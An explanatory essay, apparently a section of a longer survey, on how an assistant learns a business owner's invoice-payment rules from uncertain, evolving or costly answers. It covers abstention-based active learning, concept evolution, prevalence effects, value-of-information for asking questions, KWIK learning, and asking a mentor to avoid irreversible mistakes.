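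If the owner is undecided about gifts for clients and β is 10%, she will settle the matter after ten different gifts on average. To allow for bad luck, the proven bound includes (3/β) × ln(4/δ) questions, which is 131 for δ = 5%, in addition to those needed to learn the rule outside the undecided region. With several undecided regions, the number of extra questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions. The learner doesn't have to wait for her to decide if the region is small enough to fit within the learner's error tolerance, or if the remaining rules already give the same answers there.

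The owner might not follow this pattern. She may guess before she has made up her mind, or decide that wine is acceptable and whisky is not, which splits the group. The model assumes that her decision is permanent and was the correct label all along. It also doesn't let the learner ask what she thinks about gifts in general, which could spare her most of the ten invoices.

### What an "I don't know" reveals

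The method of Yan and colleagues treats "I don't know" as a clue that the boundary is near, rather than as a missing label. Suppose the owner's limit lies between $0 and $1,000. The assistant asks repeatedly about $250, $500 and $750, and counts how often she answers "I don't know" to each. If she gives that answer significantly more often for $500 than for $250, her limit must be closer to $500, so the assistant drops the range below $250. It can drop the range above $750 in the same way. It also compares the "yes" and "no" answers, and acts on whichever evidence becomes convincing first. Each round removes a quarter of the range.

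Declining is much less harmful than guessing. Yan and colleagues point out that an abstention, unlike a noisy label, never misleads the learner. For example, two people might judge an invoice whose distance from the limit is 1% of the whole range. One declines 99 times in 100 and is otherwise always right. The other guesses on those 99 occasions instead of declining, so is right 50.5% of the time. To place the limit to within 1%, the learner needs on the order of 100 responses from the person who declines and 10,000 from the one who guesses.

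People are unlikely to separate knowledge from guesswork so cleanly. When Hampton's students could say "maybe", they still reversed themselves, though less often. The method works despite some inconsistency, because abstentions only have to become more frequent near the limit. The repeated answers do have to be independent, so the assistant should use different invoices for similar amounts.

A more serious problem is that the rate has to depend only on distance from the boundary. If large sums make the owner nervous, she may hesitate more at $700 than at $500, even though her limit is $500. An assistant that follows her hesitation could then set the limit too high. Abstentions don't help if their rate is flat, as in Yan and colleagues' example of someone who declines 68% of questions throughout a stretch around the boundary. The learner then has to rely on the labels.

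A labeller may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the boundary. For example, an owner who leaves all software purchases to a colleague may be unable to answer questions about them. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) assumes that the learner does not know the pattern of abstentions in advance, and its two methods account for the chance of getting no answer when choosing questions. In experiments with various abstention rates, the methods were useful compared with random choice and ordinary active learning.

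Angluin and colleagues also describe a model by Frazier and colleagues in which the learner has to predict whether the oracle will answer "inside", "outside" or "I don't know" for each case. The oracle can't answer "I don't know" about a case that its other answers already settle. Under this rule, if the owner has accepted an invoice with two facts in its favour, she can't be unsure about an otherwise identical invoice with three. A real owner might still be unsure, and the assistant could point out the inconsistency to her.

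### When choosing the questions stops helping

Each of these models isolates one fault. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated several faults to see when choosing questions actively still works better than choosing them at random. Each setting had 50 simulated people, who chose between pairs of invented cases. Each case was described by 3 to 15 numerical details, and the simulated people usually preferred the case whose details had the higher weighted sum. After up to 50 comparisons, the learner predicted 1,000 new choices.

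One active method was to ask about the pair closest to the learner's current boundary, and the other was to ask about the pair with the highest expected information gain. The learner always fitted a weighted sum.

| Simulated fault | Active compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| Weights change once; five details | Information gain recovers and moves ahead, in some settings within 10 or 20 comparisons |
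| Weights change after 20 or 30 comparisons; ten details | Both active methods are often level or behind |
| The person follows if-then rules, not a weighted sum | Information gain is slightly ahead with many details; both are level or behind with few |
| The importance of some details depends on others | Both can be ahead if there are few such combinations |
| The person uses details the learner can't see | The advantage shrinks as more details are missing |
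| Random error in each final judgement | Information gain stays ahead even with large errors; the boundary method loses its lead |
| Weights vary randomly from one comparison to the next | Both are level with random choice at almost every noise level |

Before the weights changed, both active methods were always ahead of random choice. Afterwards they were at a disadvantage because they chose new questions based on outdated answers. Random choice also uses the old answers to fit a rule, but not to choose the next question. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving old answers less weight, which requires the designer to suspect that something has changed.

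The last two rows differ in where the noise enters. An error in the final judgement has the same typical size for every pair, so a large difference between the two cases outweighs it. If the weights themselves vary, a larger difference in the details also makes the noise larger, and the answer can reverse even for pairs that look clear. An owner who thinks of the burst pipe one day and her accountant the next is closer to this second pattern. The designer could better find out which pattern she follows by repeating some invoices that differ strongly in several opposing respects, because counting her contradictions near the boundary would not distinguish the two.

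This study used programs to simulate people and introduced faults one at a time. The results therefore identify conditions under which actively choosing questions can fail, but not how often real users meet those conditions. An easy precaution is to mix in some random questions and check whether the chosen ones are improving predictions.

### Choosing, comparing and ranking

The owner can also compare cases. A comparison alone does not locate the boundary, because she may prefer one invoice to another and still accept or refuse both. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues therefore combine comparisons with labels. In one type of question, the person picks the most positive or most negative word in a list and says whether it is positive. In another, the person ranks the whole list and marks the last positive word.

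The benefit depends on the answer. In an example from their interface, the most positive word in the list is "bad", and the user labels it negative. If the user's judgements fit a single scale, every other word in the list must be negative too. If the user had labelled "bad" positive, the other words could still have been positive or negative.

Their learner assumes that each word's score rises steadily with its distance from the boundary, plus some random noise. The probability of choosing a word then grows exponentially with its score. The learner selects words by expected information gain, so it avoids neutral ones such as "table", which people mostly waver about.

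The next table is for lists of four words. The last column multiplies the number of answers by the time each one takes.

| Question | Possible answers | Maximum bits | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Choose one of four and label it | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 120 | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

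Ranking reduces the number of answers by 85% but the total time by only 42%. Choosing one word takes more than twice as many answers as ranking but is still slightly faster overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also had the learner pick the questions expected to yield the most information per second, which cut learning time by more than 57% compared with active labelling alone.

The response times came from people, but programs supplied the answers in the learning experiments. For each question, a program drew a new score for every word from the range of scores that people had given it. This made the errors independent, so the experiments left out persistent mistakes. The accuracy figures also exclude words with a neutral score, such as "branch", so they mainly measure how quickly the learner handles clear cases rather than borderline ones.

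The assistant could do the equivalent of choosing a word by showing the owner four invoices and asking which one she would be most comfortable letting it pay, and whether it may pay that one. The invoices need to fit on one scale of comfort, as four repair bills that differ in price and paperwork probably do. If the list includes both the whisky and the plumber's invoice, she has to weigh a doubtful purpose against a missing order, and refusing the one she prefers would not reliably mean that she refuses the other.

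## When new cases change what the user means

The methods for handling imperfect answers assume that the owner has one rule in mind, which her answers reflect more or less accurately. But an invoice can raise a question she has never considered. Whatever she decides then becomes part of her rule, and some of her earlier labels may no longer fit. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) introduced the term *concept evolution* for this kind of change.

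A person whose concept has evolved can usually say what they decided and will stick to it, unlike someone who wavers. The University of Cambridge's *Labelling* (2024), a set of lecture notes, also separates concept evolution from *concept drift*, in which labels change over time. Drift occurs if the owner raises her limit next year because prices have risen, whereas in concept evolution she refines what she means because of the cases she considers.

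### A refund, a split payment and a subscription

Suppose the owner lets the assistant pay invoices of up to $500 if all three facts hold. Three new invoices arrive, and all three facts hold for each.

| New invoice | What she has to decide | Her decision | An earlier answer that no longer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $620, less a $200 refund for faulty goods | Does the limit apply to the bill or to what the firm still has to pay? | To what it still has to pay, so "inside" | She refused a $600 bill after the firm had paid a $150 deposit |
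| $400, the second half of an $800 job | Does the limit apply to each invoice or to the whole job? | To the whole job, so "outside" | She accepted two $300 invoices for one print order |
| $45, the first month of a subscription | Does the limit apply to a month or to a year? | To a year, which costs $540, so "outside" | She accepted the first monthly bill of $60 for online storage |

She answered all the earlier questions without hesitating, so an "I can't say" option would not have helped. Unlike the oracle in the epiphany model, she did not know there was anything to decide.

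The assistant records only the amount on the bill. After the refund, it has two invoices with the same three facts, a $620 one inside the concept and a $600 one outside it. No limit fits both answers, so the version space is empty, and the assistant can at least tell that something is wrong.

The split payment can do more harm because it may not cause a contradiction. Suppose it comes up early, when the largest invoices the owner has accepted are the two for the print order. She has now accepted $300 and refused $400, which fits a limit of $300. The assistant adopts that limit and holds back $450 invoices she would let it pay.

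The assistant has to correct the old labels and also start recording what each job costs in total, because no rule about single invoices can express her decision.

### Nine experts, four weeks apart

In one of five experiments on concept evolution by Kulesza and colleagues, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart (described in Amershi, 2016, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*). On average, each expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the labels of about 37 pages.

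Random slips could also produce 37 changes, but they should go in both directions about equally often. The researchers therefore used a test of symmetry, which checks whether changes from one label to another outnumber changes the other way. With two labels and 37 changes, a split of 25 to 12 would be statistically significant. Six of the nine experts had significantly lopsided changes, which suggests that they had become stricter or more lenient.

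The test can miss some concept evolution. The owner's decision about refunds moves some invoices into the concept, and her decision about split payments moves others out. If the numbers are similar, her changes look symmetric, even though she could give a reason for each one. A lopsided result also does not show that an expert had a good reason to change, or even noticed the change.

### Grouping cases before deciding

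*Machine Teaching* (2017) gives the example of someone who collects web pages about gardening and at first includes pages about botanical gardens, then decides that they don't belong. In ordinary labelling, people sort items into fixed categories, such as "gardening" and "not gardening", so this person would have to remember which pages were about botanical gardens and find them again. If they had labelled botanical gardens as a separate concept, they could remove those pages all at once. The extra labels don't help the learning algorithm, but they make the concept much easier to revise.

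Kulesza and colleagues built this into an interface for *structured labelling*. Within "cat" and "not cat", people can make groups, such as "lions" or "cat posters", and tag each with a short description. They can merge or split groups, or move a whole group to the other category, so they can place a group provisionally and decide later. A second version also recommends a group for each new item and displays similar items.

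In a controlled lab study, people using structured labelling revised significantly more labels and labelled more consistently than people using the ordinary method. They also preferred it, although it takes extra work to choose groups, write tags and reorganise them. Greater consistency doesn't prove that the labels are closer to what people want, because someone can apply a poor early decision consistently. But the higher number of revisions is some evidence that people did not simply stick to their first decisions.

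A patent on the interface, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes how a program can recommend groups by measuring how similar the words in two items are. This method would group two bills from the same wine merchant, but probably not a bottle of whisky and a pair of concert tickets, although the owner may want to treat both as gifts to clients. She would have to create that group herself, or a language model could suggest it.

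*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) extended the idea to crowd workers, who are paid to label data online. A requester who wants pictures of cats normally has to write guidelines that settle in advance whether cartoons and lions count. Revolt removes the need for these guidelines by using disagreements between workers to find the ambiguous items, which the workers then sort into groups of related items. The requester decides afterwards which groups belong to the concept.

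Revolt produced high-quality labels but cost more than ordinary crowd labelling. The requester recovers some of that cost by reusing the groups, because moving the boundary to include cartoons requires no new labels. Chang and colleagues also tested a version in which the workers did not collaborate, and it was less accurate and more expensive.

DynamicLabels (Park et al., 2024) is a tool that lets practitioners revise the labels themselves. It collects crowd workers' feedback on a set of categories and suggests new ones. In a study with 16 participants, the feedback helped them notice conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked. But disagreement among workers can't reveal an assumption they all share. If everyone assumes that a spending limit applies to each invoice, nobody will raise the case of a payment split across invoices.

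### How the mix of cases shifts a judgement

The owner had a reason for each of her three decisions, but a series of cases can also move a person's boundary without giving them a reason to move it.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it and paid them to resist it. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and harmless research proposals as unethical when unethical ones became rare.

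Studies of people searching for rare targets usually find the opposite. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who rarely encounter a target miss a larger share of targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) describes both widening and narrowing of the category as reliable effects and says that feedback can determine which occurs. People tend to widen the category if they aren't told whether their answers are right, and to narrow it if they are told after each answer.

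The effect can outlast the cases that caused it. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study in which people judged images of skin lesions. Their decisions in one block were affected by the share of diseased images in the previous block and by whether they had received feedback in that block.

Earlier labels can also anchor later ones. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), people labelled sentences and then labelled made-up variants of them. One participant labelled a variant both "sad" and "fearful", but said they would probably have chosen only "sad" without the scenario they had already imagined. Participants rarely added labels in this way when the variants seemed unrelated to the originals. So if an assistant changes one detail of a real invoice and asks the owner about the result, the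 answer may depend partly on what the owner said about the original.

A person may even change their goal to suit the learner. Amershi and colleagues describe students who trained a program called Wekinator to turn gestures into sounds. Some of them changed their goals to fit what the program could learn. If the owner notices that the assistant can't recognise gifts, she might likewise settle for a rule against all alcohol.

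None of these experiments tested a learner that chooses questions near the boundary, so applying them to one is an inference. Such a learner changes the mix of cases the user sees. Perhaps one ordinary invoice in 50 needs the owner's attention, but if the assistant picks invoices that split its remaining rules evenly, about half of them may. She also gets no feedback, as in the studies by Levari and colleagues, since no answer key exists for what she wants. If their effect also works in reverse, a session full of doubtful invoices would make her more lenient, because a slightly odd bill looks harmless next to the others. When she returns to routine invoices, she might object to payments she approved during the session.

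The opposite could happen if she gets feedback, for example from an accountant who comments on each mistake. Problem invoices may be so rare in everyday business that she then overlooks them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets make up well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where a miss can be fatal. Because the shift can go either way, a designer can't fix the problem by making every learned limit a little stricter.

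The assistant could measure the effect on the owner by showing them the same ten borderline invoices twice, once among mostly routine invoices and once, at least a week later, among mostly doubtful ones. With several users, half should start with the routine batch and half with the doubtful one. If people accept more of the ten in one batch than in the other, the mix is affecting their answers. The labels from the routine batch are then the better guide to what they will want in daily use. Mixing routine invoices into every session would reduce the difference, but the assistant would learn little about the rule from those questions.

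### Criteria that appear during grading

Developers who build products on language models have the same difficulty deciding what counts as a good output. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues built a tool called EvalGen, which suggests grading criteria, has the developer grade some outputs, and selects automatic checks that agree with the grades. They watched nine practitioners use it.

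The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen, so they could not have written a complete list beforehand. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*, though it is closer to concept evolution than to concept drift, because the change comes from seeing the outputs.

Criteria drift makes it harder to check an automatic grader. Suppose a developer grading 100 summaries notices at number 60 that some of them leave out who made a claim, and fails such summaries from then on. A grader that matches all 100 grades has learned two standards, while one that applies the newer standard throughout will seem to make mistakes among the first 59. The developer should regrade those before using them as a test. A new model may also make new kinds of mistakes, so criteria that were complete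 for the old model may be incomplete for the new one.

### Mistake or discovery

If the owner's new answers conflict with her old ones, a learner could look for the rule that fits most of her answers and treat the rest as errors. *Machine Teaching* notes that traditional machine learning assumes a fixed concept, which the labels define. On that assumption, inconsistency is noise, and more labels will average it out.

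The Cambridge notes describe labelling as a kind of programming, because a label can be an instruction to the system about how to behave. People revise instructions all the time, and the old version was not a mistake when they gave it. If a label is instead a measurement of something that already exists, a changed label means that one of the two measurements was wrong.

The choice determines which labels the learner should rely on. Suppose the owner has accepted 20 part-payments for larger jobs, then refuses five after her decision about split payments. A learner that averages her answers would keep paying such invoices, because she accepted 80% of them. A learner that always follows her latest answer would correctly stop, but it would also follow her on a day when a run of doubtful invoices had made her lenient.

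Neither policy works for every change, so the assistant has to find out what kind of change this is. It can show her the old and the new invoice together and ask whether they should get the same answer. If she says that the limit applies to the whole job, and gives the same answer a week later among routine invoices, she has made a decision. If she can't say why the two should differ, the new answer may be due to the mix of cases or to a slip.

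One objection to this test is that people can make up a reason for an answer they gave without one. Another is that seeing two invoices side by side may push the owner towards a consistency she doesn't need. She might be content to treat an old friend's invoices differently from everyone else's. The assistant should therefore let her call a case an exception, which changes one label without changing the rule.

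When several people label the cases, the learner also has to know whose answer counts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes tasks with one correct answer for everyone from tasks in which each person has their own, and offers a statistical method for judging which is more plausible. It criticises treating labelling errors as random, since they also depend on the case, the person and the context. The invoice assistant needs both kinds of answer. The owner can be wrong about whether two invoices belong to the same job, but only she can decide whether the limit applies to the job.

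### Reopening only the affected labels

After a new decision, the owner should not have to relabel everything. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) developed a method for finding the labels that a rule change can affect. The method requires a written rule and a record of which facts each old label depended on.

The method first compares the old rule with the new one to find what changed. It then divides the old cases into those whose labels can't have changed, those it can relabel with the new rule, and those that a person has to judge. Finally, it updates the model with the new labels and a sample of the unchanged ones, so that the model still handles the unchanged cases correctly. If a rule flags payments over $5,000 and the threshold drops to $3,000, only the payments in between need new labels. The number of cases affected doesn't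 always match the size of the change in wording.

In tests on financial, demographic, security and network data, the method reprocessed 14.7% of the old records and found 94.6% of those whose labels had changed. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining the model. The updated models were right 92.3% of the time. The method missed about one changed label in 18, so a designer should also check a few of the labels it leaves unchanged.

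The same idea saves much of the owner's time, which matters more than the computer's. Suppose she has labelled 200 invoices and refused 50 of them before deciding that the limit applies to the whole job. This only makes her rule stricter, so the 50 refusals stand. The assistant sorts the 150 accepted invoices by job.

| Accepted invoices | Number | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| The only invoice for the job | 135 | Stays "inside" |
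| Part of a job costing $500 or less in total | 8 | Stays "inside" |
| Part of a job costing more than $500 in total | 4 | Changes to "outside" |
| May be part of a larger job, but the records don't settle it | 3 | The assistant asks her |

She has to look at three invoices instead of 200. Her decision about refunds, by contrast, only makes the rule more lenient, so the assistant would reopen the refused invoices and leave the accepted ones alone.

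This is possible only if the assistant has kept enough information. A designer can build that into the questioning from the start.

1. Save the whole invoice with each label, along with the date and the other invoices in the session. Four recorded facts would not have shown which invoices belonged to one job.
2. Ask for a short reason when the owner refuses an invoice that the assistant expected her to accept, or hesitates over one. Asking every time would tire her, and most routine invoices need no explanation.
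3. Put similar invoices in groups that she can name, such as "deposits" or "gifts to clients", and let her leave a group undecided. Until she decides, the assistant asks before paying anything in that group.
4. When an answer conflicts with an earlier one, or she gives a reason that she has not given before, show her the most similar old invoice. Ask whether one of the answers was a slip, whether the case is an exception, or whether she has made a new decision.
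5. Write a new decision down as a sentence, have her confirm it, and sort the old labels as in the table. When she has to judge an old invoice again, hide her first label so that it doesn't serve as an anchor.
6. Work out the version space again from all the revised labels. The old version space is of no use, because the answers she has now withdrawn may have eliminated the right rule.
7. Give each version of the rule a date, and keep the old versions with their labels. If she asks in June why the assistant paid an invoice in March, it should check the rule that applied in March.

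Old versions of her rule are also useful if she returns to one. She might want a stricter rule in the last month of every tax year. Lamaakal's method stores earlier rules with the models trained on them, so a system can restore a rule without learning it again.

The assistant should also count the new decisions that come up in each batch of, say, 50 invoices. If the fourth batch has as many as the first, the owner is still working out her rule, and the assistant should keep asking her before paying the kinds of invoice that still raise new questions.

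## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

If the assistant keeps asking about every kind of invoice that still raises new questions, it takes up the owner's time. The bounds on the number of questions don't measure that time, because a glance at a routine bill and a ten-minute search for a contract each count as one question. The assistant needs to compare the time a question takes her with the harm her answer is likely to prevent.

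### What a question costs

Cases near the boundary can take longer to judge, though sometimes only slightly. People in the second kidney study took only a second or two longer on the controversial pairs, and the annotator of film sentences took hardly any longer on real sentences near the classifier's boundary than on random ones.

A method that halves the number of questions saves no time if each question takes twice as long. But the search that needed nine chosen invoices instead of 369 random ones would save time even if each chosen invoice took 40 times as long to judge. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, compared methods by annotation hours, estimated with a model, instead of by number of labels. Active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random selection to reach 96.5% accuracy in tagging the Penn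 Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

A question that interrupts other work costs more than the time it takes to answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the cost of notifying a person, the cost of the answer, and the cost of delay while a task waits. Suppose a notification costs the person $1 in lost concentration and an answer costs 50 cents. Asking ten questions separately then costs $15, while asking them in one batch costs $6 plus the cost of any delay.

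In one model, several agents put questions to the same person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can ask, search the records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failed search and 8% after three, so at some point it is better to ask.

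An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent works. The best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions, so an agent can't calculate its priority on its own. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

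### When to ask and when to act

Suppose the assistant is about to pay an invoice. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is unacceptable, *D* the damage if it is, *r* the chance that the owner catches an unacceptable payment when asked, and *c* the cost of the question. If the assistant pays without asking, the expected damage is *pD*. If it asks, she prevents a share *r* of that damage. The assistant should therefore ask when

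*p* × *r* × *D* > *c*.

If 3% of payments are unacceptable, each unacceptable payment does $200 of damage, and a question costs $2, whether to ask depends on how well she answers.

| | She catches 90% | She catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented per payment | $5.40 | $0.84 |
| After the cost of the question | $3.40 gained | $1.16 lost |
| Worth asking if *p* is above | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Making the question cheaper doesn't solve the problem of careless answers. Even if asking were free, $5.16 of the expected $6 of damage would remain if the owner caught 14% of problems.

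Her catch rate may also fall as the number of questions rises. Suppose she catches 14% of unacceptable payments if the assistant asks about all 1,000 payments, but 90% if it asks about only 100. Asking about everything prevents $840 of damage and costs $2,000. If the assistant can pick out the 100 riskiest payments, and these include half of the 30 unacceptable ones, asking about them prevents $2,700 of damage and costs $200. This lets through the other 15 unacceptable payments and one or two that she misses, but asking about everything would let through about 26.

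The formula leaves out good payments that she refuses by mistake. If she refuses 2% of these and each refusal leads to a $25 late fee, each question costs about 49 cents more. It also leaves out the value of an answer for later decisions. If one answer settles ten invoices that are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, even the owner who catches 14% prevents $8.40 of expected damage for $2.

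In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a more general rule that also covers choices between several actions. The agent calculates the expected value of its best action now, then the expected value of its best action after each possible answer, averaged by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is the second figure minus the first, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost. A question has no value if none of its possible answers would change the agent's action, even if they would reveal a lot about the user.

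A language model supplies the probabilities by estimating how likely each possible intention is, predicting how a user with that intention would reply to a multiple-choice or yes/no question, and re-estimating the probabilities after each imagined reply. Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and it did as well as or better than the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The method depends on the model's estimates, which matter most when the damage is large and rare. With damage of $20,000 and a catch rate of 90%, the assistant should ask if *p* is 0.02% and act if it is 0.01%, but with only a few dozen labelled invoices, no model could reliably distinguish between those two values.

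### When to end a labelling session

The assistant can use the same comparison to decide when to stop asking. Suppose the firm receives 2,000 invoices a year, the owner's limit could be anywhere in the range of amounts, and each wrong decision costs $5. If the assistant has narrowed the limit to a stretch containing a share *w* of all invoices and guesses the middle, it misjudges *w*/4 of all invoices on average. One more question halves the stretch and the error, which saves 2,000 × $5 × *w*/8, or $1,250 × *w*, in the first year.

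The first question is worth $1,250, the tenth $2.44 and the eleventh $1.22, so at $2 a question the assistant should stop after ten. If each mistake cost $500 instead of $5, it should stop after sixteen, only six more, because each question halves the remaining error. These figures assume that she answers correctly. If she wavers near her limit, the later questions are worth much less than the formula gives.

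Dong and colleagues compared stopping by net value with two simple rules: asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The table adds two other simple rules.

| Stop when | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|
| The assistant has asked a fixed number of questions | It asks too many about a simple rule and too few about a complicated one |
| Its confidence passes a threshold | The best threshold varies with the task and the cost of a question, and confidence can be high in a wrong rule, as with "power of 2" in the Number Game |
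| All remaining rules agree about every invoice in the pool | They may all lack the same fact, such as the purpose of the whisky, or a wrong answer may have eliminated the right rule |
| It has predicted the last 30 answers correctly | Even if the invoices were random, the error rate could still be as high as 9.5% |
| No single question is worth its cost | Two questions may be valuable together although neither is worth asking alone |

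The assistant can also stop asking too early if it values questions only one at a time, because two answers together may change a decision that neither would change alone. Suppose paying a proper invoice gains the firm $100, paying an improper one loses $100, and a payment is improper only if it is for a gift and the recipient is a public official. The assistant thinks each condition has a 40% chance of being true, independently of the other, so the chance that the payment is improper is 16%. Learning that either condition is true raises this to 40%, and the assistant would still pay, so it sees no value in asking either question alone. Asking both would cost $4 and prevent an expected loss of $16. The assistant can avoid this mistake by also valuing pairs of questions, or by asking directly whether the payment is for a gift to a public official.

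If the owner is tired, a designer can set a separate limit that ends the session when the owner starts to contradict herself on clear cases. The remaining questions may still be worth asking another day.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

The ask-or-act rule needs an estimate of *p*. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) avoids this by not allowing the learner to guess. In its KWIK model, cases arrive one at a time in any order. For each case, the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know" and then receive the label. A single wrong prediction counts as failure, and the learner can answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

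With a finite list of candidate rules and correct labels, the learner can keep a version space, the set of rules consistent with every label so far. It predicts when all the remaining rules agree and requests a label when they don't. Each request eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with N rules makes at most N − 1 requests.

In Li, Littman and Walsh's example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cy, there are six ways to assign the two roles.

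1. Ann and Bob come in. There will be a fight if Cy is the peacemaker, and otherwise not, so the learner answers "I don't know". A fight breaks out. Cy must be the peacemaker, and two possibilities remain.
2. Ann and Cy come in. Both remaining possibilities predict peace, so the learner predicts it, although it still doesn't know who the instigator is.
3. Ann comes in alone. The learner answers "I don't know" and sees no fight, so Bob is the instigator.

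It needed two of the five requests allowed. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs and at most 89 requests, compared with 1,024 possible groups of patrons.

An assistant that never guesses can end up asking far more questions. If it can choose which amounts to ask about, it can identify the owner's spending limit from 1,024 possibilities with ten questions. But a KWIK learner has to take the invoices as they come. If they arrive for $2, $3, $4 and so on, and the owner accepts them all, each answer eliminates only one possible limit, and the assistant asks 1,023 times. If it were allowed to guess, and always chose the answer that most of the remaining limits agreed on, it would make at most ten mistakes. The extra questions are worthwhile only where a mistake is much worse than a question.

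The guarantee holds only if the right rule is on the list and every label is correct. If someone wrongly reports a fight on the first evening, the learner eliminates the right rule and may later make a wrong prediction with full confidence. Random errors are manageable but require many answers. By their formula, the learner needs 738 independent answers to estimate how often the owner accepts a certain kind of invoice to within five percentage points with 95% reliability. Even that many answers don't help against persistent errors.

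### Noticing what the examples leave open

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists eight research problems for keeping capable AI systems in line with their operators' interests. The first, *inductive ambiguity identification*, is to make a system detect when its training examples don't settle how to treat a new case, and ask a person only when necessary.

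They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network that was trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Its training pictures showed all the Soviet tanks on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so it learned to recognise the weather. A better system would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about one.

A KWIK learner with one rule for the type of tank and another for brightness would find that the rules disagree about an American tank in sunshine, and would request a label. But Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple classes of rules, and that the right rule may be missing from the class. A system that tracks its uncertainty with probabilities has a similar problem, because it has to represent brightness as something that might matter.

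The system's own behaviour can also make future cases differ from the training examples, which undermines many statistical guarantees. In their example, the Soviets learn that the system is in use and start disguising their tanks. Suppliers who learn that the assistant pays anything under $500 without asking might split larger bills.

Asking "only when necessary" is also difficult because any set of examples leaves countless questions open. If the invoices the owner accepted all happened to arrive on weekdays and in black ink, the assistant could ask about weekends and blue ink before it asked about gifts. It needs some idea of which differences people care about, or its questions will use up her patience. Taylor and colleagues' proposal also relies on her to label the unfamiliar cases correctly, and those may be the ones she finds unclear.

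### Asking a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes

Most learning methods assume that a learner can recover from its mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies the case where one mistake may do irreparable harm. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner never finds out how risky its own actions were.

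Success requires getting through every step without a catastrophe, so the chances for the individual steps are multiplied. Small risks therefore build up, and a low average error rate isn't enough. If 500,000 wrong actions each carry a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 0.7%.

They first prove that the task is impossible in general. If the learner asks about a shrinking share of cases, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the cases into many groups, where knowing the right action in one group doesn't help the learner find it in the others. The learner never asks about most groups, so it has to guess in those, and the risks of its wrong guesses add up.

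The task becomes possible under two further assumptions. First, the mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions. Second, if the learner copies what the mentor did in another case, the added risk must be at most a constant times the distance between the two cases, so that similar cases are similarly safe. The learner then combines two precautions.

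1. It keeps a weight for each possible mentor policy, asks at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. This limits how often it is wrong.
2. Before acting, it looks for a similar case in which the mentor took the action it is considering. If there is none close enough, it asks. This limits how bad any one mistake can be.

As the number of steps grows, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to learners that also have to earn rewards in a world where some actions can't be undone.

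The share of steps that involve a question may fall very slowly. For cases described by *n* numbers, the follow-up's bound on the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)). Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one number, 250,000 with four and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues describe this as barely an improvement on asking at a constant rate, and suggest starting with a set of recorded examples. Their method also needs a perfect measure of similarity between cases. An assistant that compared invoices by amount and supplier would treat the whisky as similar to an ordinary purchase and pay for it without asking.

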